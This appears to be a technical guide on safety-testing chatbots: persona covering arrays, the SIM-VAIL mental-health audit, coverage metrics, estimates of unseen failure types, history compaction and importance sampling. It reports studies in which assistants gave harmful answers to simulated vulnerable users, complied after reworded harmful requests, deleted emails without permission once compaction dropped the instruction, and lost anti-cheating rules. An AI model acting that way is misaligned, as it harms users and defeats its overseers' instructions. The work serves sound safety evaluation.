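A persona generator can produce thousands of profiles, but the tester still has to decide which traits to combine. Some failures depend on a single trait, as when an assistant gives poor advice to teenagers whatever their other traits. Others come from an *interaction*, in which the effect of one trait depends on the value of another. Suppose an assistant fails in 1% of conversations with calm users who have no stored memories, 5% with users in crisis who have no stored memories, and 3% with calm users who have stored memories. If the two effects added up, the failure rate for users in crisis with stored memories would be 7%. If it is actually 20%, the other 13 percentage points come from the interaction, which a tester who changed one trait at a time would miss.

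### Covering arrays

Twelve traits with four values each give 16.8 million possible profiles. The traits form 66 pairs, each with 16 combinations of values, for a total of 1,056 value pairs. They also form 220 sets of three, each with 64 combinations, for a total of 14,080 value triples. Every profile contains 66 of the value pairs and 220 of the triples, so a tester can cover all the pairs with very few of the possible profiles. A set of tests that does this is called a *covering array*. In an array of strength t, every combination of values of any t traits appears in at least one test, which is called *t-way coverage*. An array of strength 2 gives pairwise coverage.

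A small example has four traits with three values each, which allow 81 profiles. Nine tests are enough to reach every pair.

| Test | Age | Mood | Stored memories | Reaction to a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teenager | Calm | None | Accepts it |
| 2 | Teenager | Low | Hobbies | Rephrases |
| 3 | Teenager | In crisis | Past worries | Pleads |
| 4 | Adult under 65 | Calm | Hobbies | Pleads |
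| 5 | Adult under 65 | Low | Past worries | Accepts it |
| 6 | Adult under 65 | In crisis | None | Rephrases |
| 7 | 65 or over | Calm | Past worries | Rephrases |
| 8 | 65 or over | Low | None | Pleads |
| 9 | 65 or over | In crisis | Hobbies | Accepts it |

There are 54 value pairs and each test contains six, so no smaller set could include them all. Here each pair appears exactly once.

However, the nine tests cover only 36 of the 108 triples. The only test with a teenager in crisis includes memories of past worries. If the assistant failed only when a teenager in crisis had memories of hobbies, perhaps because the hobbies made a dangerous request look innocent, none of the nine tests would reveal the failure. The array also doesn't identify which pair caused a failure. If only test 3 fails, any of its six pairs could be responsible, and the tester has to run more tests to find out which.

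For the 12 traits, covering every pair of values from different traits takes at least 16 tests, and a standard construction does it with 28. Any three traits have 64 possible combinations of values, so 25 tests can cover at most 39% of them and 28 tests at most 44%. Covering every triple of values from different traits takes at least 64 tests.

Covering arrays help most when each test takes a lot of work, for example because clinicians read every conversation. A tester who can run 300 profiles, and chooses each value at random with equal probability, will almost certainly cover all the pairs, along with about 99% of the triples and 69% of the combinations of four. Sampling profiles at their natural frequencies works much less well, because two independent traits that each occur in 1% of users occur together in only one user in 10,000.

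### Why software testers stop at low orders

*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the evidence that made covering arrays popular. Kuhn and colleagues studied fault reports from several software projects and found that pairwise tests could have detected over 70% of the faults, and three-way tests about 90%. Most faults involved only one or two parameters, and few involved more than six. *Using Combinatorial Optimization to Design a High quality LLM Solution* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2024) relies on the same pattern to reduce about 200,000 combinations of settings to 12 or 13 tests for a language-model program that summarizes code.

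Chatbots may not follow this pattern. A fault in ordinary software usually appears every time the values that trigger it are combined, so one test per pair is enough. A chatbot might fail with a certain pair in only 10% of conversations, and testers would then need 29 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Running each of 28 profiles 29 times takes 812 conversations, which is still practical, but a failure rate of 1% would require about ten times as many.

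Traits are also harder to separate than software settings. A tester can change the web browser without changing the operating system, but when a simulated user changes from calm to in crisis, the language model playing the user may also write shorter messages or disclose more. Amidei and colleagues found an extreme case, in which raising a score for antisocial behaviour changed the sexual orientation of nearly everyone a model invented. With side effects like these, an array that balances the assigned traits would still produce unbalanced conversations.

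Some combinations are impossible, such as a user with memory switched off and a long list of stored memories. In an example from Qin and colleagues, two of 36 combinations break a rule about which network can run with which browser, and nine tests cover all the pairs that remain. The tester has to state such rules before building the array, because deleting a test afterward for containing an impossible pair would also remove the other pairs it covers.

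Testers can check whether it is enough to test combinations of only a few traits. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) does this for programs that classify images and text. Suppose a program classifies 90% of images correctly after a change of contrast, 80% after a change of scale and 70% after blurring. If the changes act independently, it should get 72% right after the first two and 50.4% after all three. The tester runs the combinations of two changes and uses a chi-squared test to compare the results with these predictions. If they match, the tester can calculate the results for three changes instead of running them.

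If they don't match, Arif and colleagues train a small statistical model on the results for one and two changes. In five classification tasks, its estimates of overall accuracy under three or four changes were off by less than 7%. That margin is impressive for image classifiers, but a chatbot's failure rate may itself be well below 7%. The method also starts from an unaltered image, and there is no unaltered user, since everyone has some age and some mood. The tester would have to choose a reference user, and the predictions could depend on the choice.

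### A grid of vulnerabilities and intentions

Some of the best evidence on how user traits combine comes from SIM-VAIL, a set of simulated conversations about mental health. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues crossed five psychological vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six intentions. The simulated users wanted the chatbot to confirm their beliefs, approve a risky action, reassure them, become their main emotional support, play down their symptoms, or glorify their condition.

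Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 user profiles in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. It did this through Petri, an open-source testing tool, with instructions to stay in character while trying to draw out a harmful response. Each conversation ended when Sonnet judged that it had succeeded, or after ten exchanges. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored each conversation from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful).

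The table gives an F value for each factor, which compares how much scores differ across the factor's levels with how much they differ between repeats of the same conversation. A value near 1 means the factor has no detectable effect. Because every combination has three repeats, readers can also use the F values to calculate how much of the variation in scores each factor explains, after allowing for chance.

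| Source of variation | F value | Approximate share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | F(4, 540) = 105.72 | 15% |
| Intention | F(5, 540) = 26.68 | 5% |
| Vulnerability × intention | F(20, 540) = 17.42 | 12% |
| Chatbot | F(8, 540) = 102.4 | 29% |
| Vulnerability × chatbot | F(32, 540) = 4.65 | 4% |
| Intention × chatbot | F(40, 540) = 2.31 | 2% |
| All three together | F(160, 540) = 1.6 | 3% |
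| Differences between repeats | – | 29% |

The pairing of vulnerability and intention accounts for over a third of the variation among the 30 profiles when their scores are averaged over chatbots. This is nearly as much as vulnerability alone explains, and more than twice as much as intention alone. A tester could have run two thirds fewer conversations by trying every vulnerability with one intention and every intention with one vulnerability, but would have learned nothing about the effect of pairing them.

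The users with OCD, for example, had the lowest scores overall, but their conversations became more concerning when they sought emotional dependence on the chatbot or approval for a risky action. A tester who dropped this low-scoring group to save money would have missed that. For users with depression, mania or psychosis, the intentions that tended to produce high scores were dependence, glorification and playing down symptoms.

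The chatbots' average scores differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest at 1.02, almost the minimum possible, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. In an analysis that combined 13 kinds of risk, Grok 3 and Grok 4 did about as well as the other chatbots when the user had OCD, but far worse when the user was manic. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may not apply to current products.

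Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the users, which might have favoured it, so Weilnhammer and colleagues tested it again with GPT-5 as both user and judge. Its score rose to 1.9. They point out that this is still lower than any other chatbot's score, but those scores come from the original test and might also have risen with GPT-5 in those roles.

The evidence for the automated judge is mixed. Its scores correlated closely with those of a second model, GPT-5.2 (0.91), but two models can make the same mistake. The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that one reviewer found the first version unpersuasive without human validation. In response, the team had 27 doctors give 488 ratings of single exchanges, which correlated with the automated ratings at 0.49. Pairs of doctors agreed less with each other (0.41), so the judge did about as well as another doctor would have, on a question that doctors find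 hard. The judge agreed more closely (0.73, where 1 is perfect) with a psychiatrist on the team who scored a third of the conversations in full.

SIM-VAIL can't show how often people have such conversations, because the simulated users were trying to cause failures, as the University of Oxford also said when announcing the study. It also can't show whether three or more user traits interact. The three-way result in the table is between two user traits and the chatbot. The grid covers every pairing of vulnerability and intention, but the tests didn't systematically vary age, language or stored memories. A reviewer noted that some users in recent tragedies had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, whereas the simulated conversations had at most ten exchanges.

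### What a reduced set of tests misses

Measuring what a small set of tests misses requires running the full set too. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) did this for models that answer questions about images. It combined five kinds of image distortion, such as blur, with five kinds of text error, such as mistyped letters. Each distortion and each error came in four strengths, which made 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions. Four models produced a total of 2.6 million responses.

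The clearest results are for two Qwen models, which answered 540 and 658 questions correctly both in the original form and with each of the 40 single changes. They failed 29% and 26% of those questions, respectively, in at least one of the 400 combinations. Only about 0.5% of the individual responses were wrong, so an average over responses would have made both models look almost perfect.

A cautious tester might also run the 25 combinations in which both changes have maximum strength. Of the questions that passed those as well, 14% and 11% still failed in some milder combination. With the 100 equal-strength combinations instead, the figures were 8% and 7%. So testing the extremes doesn't guarantee that everything in between is safe. An assistant that passes tests with the most severely ill and insistent users could likewise fail with other users, if a milder crisis or a politer request is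 harder to recognize.

With 400 chances to fail, some questions will fail by chance or because of a grading error. Wan and Wang reran the failed combinations, and about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of matched successes turned into failures. They also reviewed 71 failures by hand and judged 57 clearly valid. Most of the gap therefore seems real. The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to chatbots, since the models were small and blurred images are not much like user traits.

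### Distance, embeddings and neurons

Another way to measure coverage is the distance from an untested profile to the nearest test. For a profile x and a set of tests T, this is

d(x,T) = the smallest number of traits in which x differs from any test in T.

The tester can report the average distance or the largest. In the nine-test example, each of the 81 profiles differs from some test in at most one trait. With 12 traits of four values each, 28 tests may include every pair, but at least 60% of profiles will differ from every test in six or more traits, however the tests are chosen. With 1,000 tests, at least 60% still differ from every test in four or more. The distance therefore gives a better sense of how much the tester is assuming about untested users. But unless the tester assigns weights to the traits, it counts a change of hobby as much as a change from calm to suicidal.

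Conversations have no fixed list of traits, so testers can instead measure how widely the tests' embeddings spread, much as the diversity scores in *Persona Generators* do for questionnaire answers. But texts with similar meanings can carry very different risks. In the garage example from *DailySafe*, a vehicle height of 2.26 metres instead of 2.00 makes the plan dangerous, yet the two conversations would probably have almost identical embeddings. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) discards test messages whose embeddings are too similar to those of other tests, which saves money but could remove one test from a pair like this.

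*Neuron coverage* instead measures activity inside the model. In its simplest form, it is the share of the network's units whose activity exceeds a threshold in at least one test. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this and related measures help to find errors in language models. The study started with 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly, then added either altered texts that caused errors or altered texts that didn't. The texts that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than the harmless ones, so the increase came mainly from adding new text, whether or not the model got it wrong.

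With a low threshold, coverage of one model (BERT) had already reached 100% before Ren and colleagues added anything. Using coverage to guide the creation of new tests produced slightly more errors (the paper gives the increase as 3.35% in one place and 4.56% in another). The measures were better at recognizing whether a set of texts was varied. *RACC* (2026) proposes tracking only the internal signals related to safety, separately and in combination, which sounds more promising. Any such method needs access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial chatbots usually don't have.

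### Estimating the chance of an unseen kind of failure

A tester can also estimate coverage from the failures themselves. Suppose 1,000 random conversations reveal various types of failure, and 12 of the types appear exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next conversation will show a new type is

n₁ / n = 12 / 1,000 = 1.2%,

where n₁ is the number of types seen once and n is the number of conversations. To see why, imagine removing each conversation in turn. If no conversation contains two of the rare types, then in 12 of the 1,000 cases the removed conversation would have a type of failure that is absent from the other 999. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), the statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 after working with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park.

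The guaranteed accuracy is poor. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound which says that, with probability 1 − γ, the estimate is wrong by at most

1/n + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ) / n).

For 1,000 conversations and 95% confidence, the bound on the error is 16 percentage points. This bound has to hold for every possible mix of failure types, and the usual error is much smaller. If five other types appeared exactly twice, the typical error would be about 0.5 percentage points under a standard approximation.

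Testers who watch the estimate and stop when it looks low will tend to stop after a lucky run. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, avoid this problem with an imaginary betting game. To check whether the chance of a new failure type could still be as high as 1%, a player starts with one dollar and bets before each conversation that it will show nothing new. Each win increases the player's money by at most 1%, and each loss can take nearly all of it. If the true chance were 1% or more, the player would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. Reaching 20 dollars therefore rules out a chance that high with 95% confidence, no matter when the testing stops. This takes at least about 300 conversations, and usually more, because the full method splits the money across different bet sizes and starting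 times. On records of real coding sessions, the method gave tighter limits than a simple Good–Turing limit designed for a single look at the data.

The 1.2% depends on what counts as a new type. If the tester treats all bad medical advice as one type, few types will appear only once, and the estimate will be low. If the tester treats each drug as a separate type, the estimate will be higher. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, and a type that the tests missed could be deadly. With 12 types seen once and five seen twice, a formula named after the statistician Anne Chao gives an estimate of at least 12² / (2 × 5), or about 14, missed types.

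More importantly, the estimate applies only to further conversations from the same source. If no simulated user would spend three weeks on a grand theory, as Allan Brooks did, the 1.2% doesn't include failures like his. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations that have appeared in testing but too rarely to support a conclusion. A tester could use it to estimate what share of real use falls into groups with fewer than, say, 30 test conversations.

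### Combining moves into histories

Histories also differ in the order of their messages, which adds to the combinations to cover. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CarryOnBench, which builds conversations from seven kinds of user message. In three of them, the user clarifies a harmless purpose by explaining it, asking again with the purpose included, or turning to a related subject. In two others, the user pressures the assistant by objecting to its answer or rephrasing the request. The last two are a hesitation and a brief reply such as "I see".

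Each conversation opens with one of 398 requests that sound harmful but have an innocent purpose, such as a marketing student's question about impersonating a celebrity online. One to five moves follow. There are seven types of move, so 19,607 sequences are possible. Zheng and colleagues used rules to remove unrealistic sequences and then sampled from the rest, which gave 1,866 different sequences, or flows. Gemini 3 Flash turned each move into a message that fitted the conversation so far.

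Across the 14 models, the answer after users explained their purpose contained 16.4 percentage points more of the information they needed than the model's average answer. The answer after an objection contained 7.1 points less. But in conversations with at least one clarification, the share with a harmful answer was higher than in the first answers alone, by between 4 points (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 56 points (Qwen3-Next-80B). Part of this increase is due to the conversations being longer. The judge also applied general safety rules, so some of these answers may have been safe for the marketing student.

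Each request went through only 15 of the 1,866 flows, so the 5,970 conversations cover less than 1% of the possible pairs of request and flow. The flows are also fixed in advance, so a user may object even if the assistant has already helped. This makes the moves easy to compare but the conversations less realistic.

Pairwise coverage can be extended to histories, but it is easy to achieve and means little. Suppose there are ten kinds of session, and the tester wants every kind to come before every other kind, and before itself, at least once. A single history of 20 sessions can do this by running through the ten kinds in order and then in reverse. If the assistant then failed, the tester could not tell which of the 100 ordered pairs was responsible. If it didn't fail, a quarrel in session 3 might still have affected its answer had the test question come in session 4 instead of after so many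 other sessions.

### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

A coverage measure is useful if tests with higher coverage find more failures for the same testing effort. Pairwise and higher-order coverage do well by this standard in ordinary software. Qin and colleagues compared nearly 300,000 sets of tests for eight open-source programs and found that the share of value combinations covered was a valid predictor of how many faults a set would find. Measures of how evenly the tests were spread generally took less computation.

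Wan and Wang's results allow a similar comparison for AI models. They gave each method 25 combinations per question and counted how many of the questions with a hidden failure it found.

| How the 25 combinations were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array (average of 64) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that most often made other models fail | 80% | 80% |

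Pairwise coverage was better than chance, but testing the strongest changes first found more failures than even the best of the 64 arrays. Choosing combinations that had made other models fail worked better still, and it also worked on images not used to choose them. For a chatbot, this suggests starting with the combinations that made earlier models fail. A tester with no earlier results could use a covering array and a clinician's judgment of which values are most dangerous.

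Sorokin and colleagues, most of them at BMW, also compared methods with a fixed budget. Their method, which uses earlier test results to choose features such as topic and writing style, found on average 2.5 times as many failures as the existing methods they tried, including random and coverage-based testing. It may not have found 2.5 times as many kinds of failure, because a search that finds one weak spot may keep returning to it.

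Counting failures also requires a reliable judge. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which automated classifiers flagged 312 cases where rewording a harmful request seemed to turn a refusal into compliance. People confirmed only 19 of them. With that many false positives, a method could appear to find the most failures by producing conversations that the judge misclassifies. A fair comparison should therefore count distinct failures that a person has confirmed. It should also use sets with the same number of conversations, because a larger set will usually have higher coverage and reveal more failures even if the coverage measure is worthless.

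## Replacing long histories with short summaries

Most differences between the 10^50 possible histories of a year's use probably don't matter. An assistant's answer to a question about fasting is unlikely to depend on whether the user asked for a recipe in session 12 or session 13. A tester can therefore try to replace the history h with a *summary* s(h), such as "distressed, trusts the assistant, was refused once", that has far fewer possible values, and test a few histories for each value.

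### When a summary loses nothing

The replacement is exact if histories with the same summary always have the same failure rate for a given profile:

p(u,h) = p(u,h′) whenever s(h) = s(h′).

Someone who knows the profile and the summary then learns nothing more about the failure rate from the rest of the history. Statisticians call this kind of summary a *sufficient statistic*. For example, the number of heads in 100 flips is enough to estimate a coin's chance of landing heads, because the order of the flips adds no information.

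In reinforcement learning, where programs learn to choose actions over many steps, merging equivalent situations is called *state abstraction*. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give two conditions for a summary to replace a full history without loss. The summary must contain enough information to calculate the expected result of the next action and to predict the next summary. A single-message test needs only the first condition, but a simulated month of conversations needs both, because each session starts from the summary of the previous ones. Keeping only the last ten messages generally fails, since a refusal eleven messages ago may still affect what happens next.

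In practice the conditions hold only roughly. Suppose the failure rates of histories with the same profile and summary never differ by more than ε. If the tester runs one history per summary, each rate is off by at most ε, apart from sampling error, and so is any weighted average of the rates. Over n conversations the errors can add up. If the summary also sends a share δ of the probability to the wrong next summary each time, the chance of at least one failure is off by at most

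n · (ε + δ).

With 30 conversations, an ε of 0.1 percentage points and a δ of 1 point, the bound is 33 points, which is useless as a guarantee, though the real error would usually be smaller. Bounds are even looser for programs that choose their actions from merged states. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) merges situations in which the long-term value of every action differs by at most ε. The program then loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in long-term value, where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.99, the limit is 20,000ε on a scale that runs only to 100.

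A tester who wants only the average failure rate can draw real histories at random from those that share a summary. The average is then right even if the summary omits something important, because the omitted differences appear in their natural proportions. But the average could be low even if a minority of the histories are dangerous.

### Stored memory and full transcripts

Some assistants start each conversation with nothing but stored notes from earlier sessions. If m(h) is the notes and c is the current conversation, then

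P(y | h) = P(y | m(h), c).

Two users with the same notes and the same current conversation get the same distribution of answers, even if the sessions that produced the notes were different. A tester can therefore write the notes directly instead of simulating a year of sessions.

The judge still needs to know more than the assistant does. If a user mentioned a penicillin allergy in March and the notes left it out, a judge who sees only the notes can't tell that recommending penicillin is a failure. The tester can fix this by putting the allergy in the profile. Invented notes may also be better than the ones a real memory system would write. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) found that as sessions get longer, the memory written from them gets smaller and loses facts that later questions need. So the tester should run at least some full sessions through the memory system and check the notes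 it writes.

There can also be far too many exact states to test. If a product stores 20 facts out of a possible 1,000, there are about 3 × 10^41 possible sets. If the assistant can search old conversations, the state includes the whole archive, because any of it might appear in a later answer.

When the whole transcript is in the context window (the text a model can read at once), every word of it can affect the answer, so any summary is an approximation. Using only the latest message is a poor approximation. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, searched two collections of real conversations for requirements such as a budget or a correction. In 50.3% of the conversations in one collection and 44.8% in the other, at least one kind of requirement appeared earlier but not in the user's last message. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026)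 found that assistants' answers became less safe as conversations went on, and did not recover when the user's messages became safer again.

### A summary with five fields

A tester might summarize each history like this:

| Field | Possible values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | None, mild, severe, in crisis | 4 |
| Trust in the assistant | Low, moderate, high | 3 |
| Main topic of recent sessions | Ten broad kinds | 10 |
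| Earlier refusals | None; user accepted; user kept pressing; assistant gave in | 4 |
| Stored facts | None; unrelated to the request; suggest a risk; suggest an innocent reason | 4 |

This gives 4 × 3 × 10 × 4 × 4 = 1,920 states. For one profile and one request, running 300 conversations in each state takes 576,000 conversations, or $5,760 at one cent each. A covering array could include every pair of values in 40 tests. The last field separates facts that suggest an innocent reason for the request because such memories made harmful answers more common in PS-Bench.

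On average, about 5 × 10^46 of the 10^50 histories share each summary, and they surely don't all have the same failure rate. More fields would reduce these differences, but a sixth field with four values would raise the number of states to 7,680. A tester with many transcripts could also have a program learn the summary. *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) shows that decisions based on a learned summary are close to the best possible if the summary roughly meets both conditions.

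### Testing whether a summary is good enough

To test a summary, the tester takes two different histories that share it, sends the same next message many times after each, and compares the failure rates. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level takes about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs per history.

| Failure rates of the two histories | Runs needed per history |
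|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 60 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

The test therefore needs far more conversations for rare failures than for common ones. If a tester runs 60 conversations per history and finds no difference, that rules out very little, because a test of that size would usually miss the difference between failure rates of 5% and 10%.

One pair also says almost nothing about the other histories with that summary. It is better to run many pairs a few times each and estimate the typical difference. With n runs per history and observed rates r₁ and r₂, the quantity

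(r₁ − r₂)² − [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (n − 1)

equals the true squared difference on average, because the second term removes the part due to chance. At failure rates near 5%, 500 pairs with 20 runs per history take 20,000 conversations and can detect a typical difference of roughly three percentage points. Random pairs may miss the worst cases, so the tester should add pairs that differ in suspicious ways, such as a user who became distressed over months and one who became equally distressed overnight.

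The closest published experiment is in *Beyond the Final Prompt* (Tannenbaum, 2026). A model answered the final message of 180 real conversations with the full history, with no history, and with a summary of the history in at most 160 words. The same model wrote the summary in a separate call, without seeing the final message. A second model judged whether the answers differed enough to change what the user would do. The answers without any history differed from the full-history answers in 44.7% of cases, and those with the summary differed in 30.8%. On average, though, the summary answers satisfied the request almost as well as the full-history ones (3.78 against 3.80 out of 4).

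The 30.8% figure is probably too high as a measure of what the summary lost. Two answers to the same full history would sometimes have differed too, but each condition had only one answer per conversation, so we can't tell how much of the 30.8% is due to chance. The experiment also excluded self-harm and high-stakes medical, legal and financial requests, which safety testers care about most.

### What summaries leave out

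Assistants that work on long tasks already replace their own histories with summaries when the context window fills up, a step called *compaction*. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an assistant to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, the assistant never deleted emails without permission before compaction, but it did so in 30 of them afterward. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction. Across a larger set of tests, summaries and other shortened histories kept an average of 17% of such instructions.

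Wang and colleagues also measure how much of an instruction's effect on behaviour survives:

effective retention = (c_summary − c_none) / (c_best − c_none).

Here c is the share of answers that follow the instruction, measured with the summary, with no instruction, and with the instruction repeated just before the question. A ratio of 1 means that the summary preserved the instruction's whole effect. A tester could use the same ratio for a warning sign, such as an earlier mention of suicide, by counting safe answers instead.

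Ordinary performance scores can hide these losses. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), programming assistants lost about one of three rules against cheating at the first compaction and about two by the tenth. Compacting more often hardly changed the task scores of the two models with the largest context windows. In real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Omitting such instructions seems to matter more than shortening the history. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports no violations with the full context or with a summary that kept the limits on what the assistant could do, and an 87% violation rate with a summary that omitted them.

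Some evidence favours summaries. Hayashi and Shin (2026), in *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?*, asked two models to choose the reply that best suited a user. With a summary about 5% as long as the history, the models chose correctly 43.3% and 50.0% of the time, close to the 43.3% and 54.4% with the full history. But when the user had asked the assistant to forget a preference, accuracy was 33.3 points lower with the summary than with the full history, because the summary could keep the preference and omit the request to forget it. Only 30 questions were of this type, though both models showed the same drop.

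Summarizing is difficult partly because an assistant has to do it before it knows what the user will ask. In *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted facts such as a drug allergy in 100 conversations and compressed the model's internal record of each conversation to a fifth of its size. The model later recalled the facts 0–1% of the time, compared with 97% with the full record. When the compression could take the later question into account, recall exceeded 80% with two of the methods. In 99% of the failures, the assistant asked the user for the missing fact instead of inventing one, which is fairly safe. Unlike the assistant, testers know the question in advance and can choose fields to suit it.

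Even an accurate summary may change the assistant's behaviour. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) converted whole requests into lists of numbers designed to preserve their content, and one model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 62.8% to 10.9%. The models were small and old, and most products use written summaries, so the size of the drop would probably be different in those products. A summary can also add a problem that the history didn't have. *MemEvoBench* (2026) describes assistants that treat an early, tentative impression in memory as a settled diagnosis, even after the user's symptoms have changed.

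### OpenAI's safety summaries

One remedy is to store the important facts separately. When Wang and colleagues had a small model keep a list of the user's instructions and attached it to each summary, over 90% of the instructions survived. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes a similar approach called *safety summaries*, which are short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern.

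In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. In difficult tests of GPT-5.5 Instant that spanned several conversations, the updates increased safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within single long conversations, the gains were 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so if the gains are relative, 39% could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%.

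None of these figures shows whether the notes preserve failure rates. The ratings cover only the notes, and a relevant, accurate note can still omit a fact that would have changed the answer. The gains come from comparing ChatGPT before and after the updates, which also included new training. To find out whether failure rates are preserved, OpenAI would have to compare answers given with the notes to answers given with the full earlier conversations. The notes also matter to outside testers because they are part of the state. A new test account has no notes, so ChatGPT may respond to it differently than it would to someone who talked about suicide last week.

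### Slow changes in tone

A list of facts is least likely to capture gradual change. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tested three models told to keep a particular manner for 100 turns. Over those turns, all three became warmer and more humanlike despite instructions to be cold, and those told to be sarcastic became less hostile. In child-safety tests, *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) found that repeated follow-up questions gradually weakened the responses, especially on sensitive subjects such as self-harm.

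A summary can miss such drift even if it has a field for it. Suppose an assistant's warmth rises by one point per session on a 100-point scale, and the field records only low, medium or high. If a model updates the field by comparing each session with the previous summary, it may find no change each time, and the field could still be "low" after 60 sessions. The tester can avoid this by scoring warmth as a number, or by comparing the latest session with the first. Leaving out the assistant's replies would make the drift even harder to detect. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that dropping a model's earlier replies often made little difference to the quality of its answers, but the assistant's change of tone would show in those replies.

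The user's tone matters too. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) ran 14,256 simulations of 60 sessions each, based on the chat histories of 22 real people. In two thirds of the simulations, the user had a mental health crisis halfway through. Each person's life story stayed the same while the writing style varied, for example between plain, upset and reserved. The style changed how often and when the assistant gave recommendations, but a summary that records only events and facts would be identical across these cases. After a crisis, the assistant often recommended next steps before the user was ready, especially when recovery had stalled. A field that records only "had a crisis" would leave out how the recovery was going.

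These results come from one assistant model and a small model simulating the users, so they don't show how large the effect is in real products. They still suggest adding fields for writing style and stage of recovery. A tester can also keep the last few exchanges word for word alongside the summary, which preserves the current tone but makes the test history longer.

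## Estimating rare failures by importance sampling

Shorter histories make each test cheaper, but measuring rare failures still takes many tests. If an assistant fails in 1 in 100,000 conversations, a tester who samples at random needs about 10 million of them to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the failure rate. At one cent each, that costs 100,000 dollars, nearly all of it spent on conversations in which nothing goes wrong. With *importance sampling*, the tester runs risky cases much more often than they occur in real life, then weights each result to correct for this.

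### The estimator

To keep the formulas short, let h include the user's profile as well as the history, and let p(h) be the share of real conversations that have it. (So p is a share of use here, not a failure probability.) The tester draws cases from a *proposal distribution* q(h), which favours the risky ones. If Fᵢ is 1 when test i fails and 0 otherwise, the estimate from N tests is

failure rate ≈ (1/N) Σ [p(hᵢ) / q(hᵢ)] · Fᵢ.

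The ratio p(h)/q(h) is the *importance weight*. A case that the tester runs 50 times as often as it occurs counts for one fiftieth.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. A test draws case h with probability q(h), and the case then fails with some probability f(h), so the average contribution of one test is

Σ q(h) · [p(h) / q(h)] · f(h) = Σ p(h) · f(h),

which is the true failure rate. Since q cancels out, any proposal gives the right answer on average, provided that q(h) is above zero for every case that occurs in real use and can fail. If the tester leaves a dangerous kind of history out of q, the estimate leaves it out too, and running more tests won't help.

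Some proposals give estimates that vary more than others. If each case either always failed or never failed, the ideal proposal would draw only the failing cases, in their natural proportions. Every test would then have the same weight, equal to the failure rate, so a single test would give the exact answer. Building this proposal requires already knowing the failure rate, but a practical proposal should likewise produce many failures with nearly equal weights.

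### A risky group that makes up half the test

Take a group that makes up 1% of users. A tester gives it 500 of 1,000 tests.

| Group | Share of users | Tests | Failures | Weight | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1% | 500 | 25 | 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 | 0.050% |
| Everyone else | 99% | 500 | 1 | 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 | 0.198% |

The estimated failure rate is 0.248%, and 80% of it comes from the single failure among everyone else. If that conversation had gone well, the estimate would have been 0.05%, while one more failure like it would have raised the estimate to 0.446%. The standard error is about 0.20 percentage points, which is worse than the 0.16 points that 1,000 random tests would give at the same failure rate.

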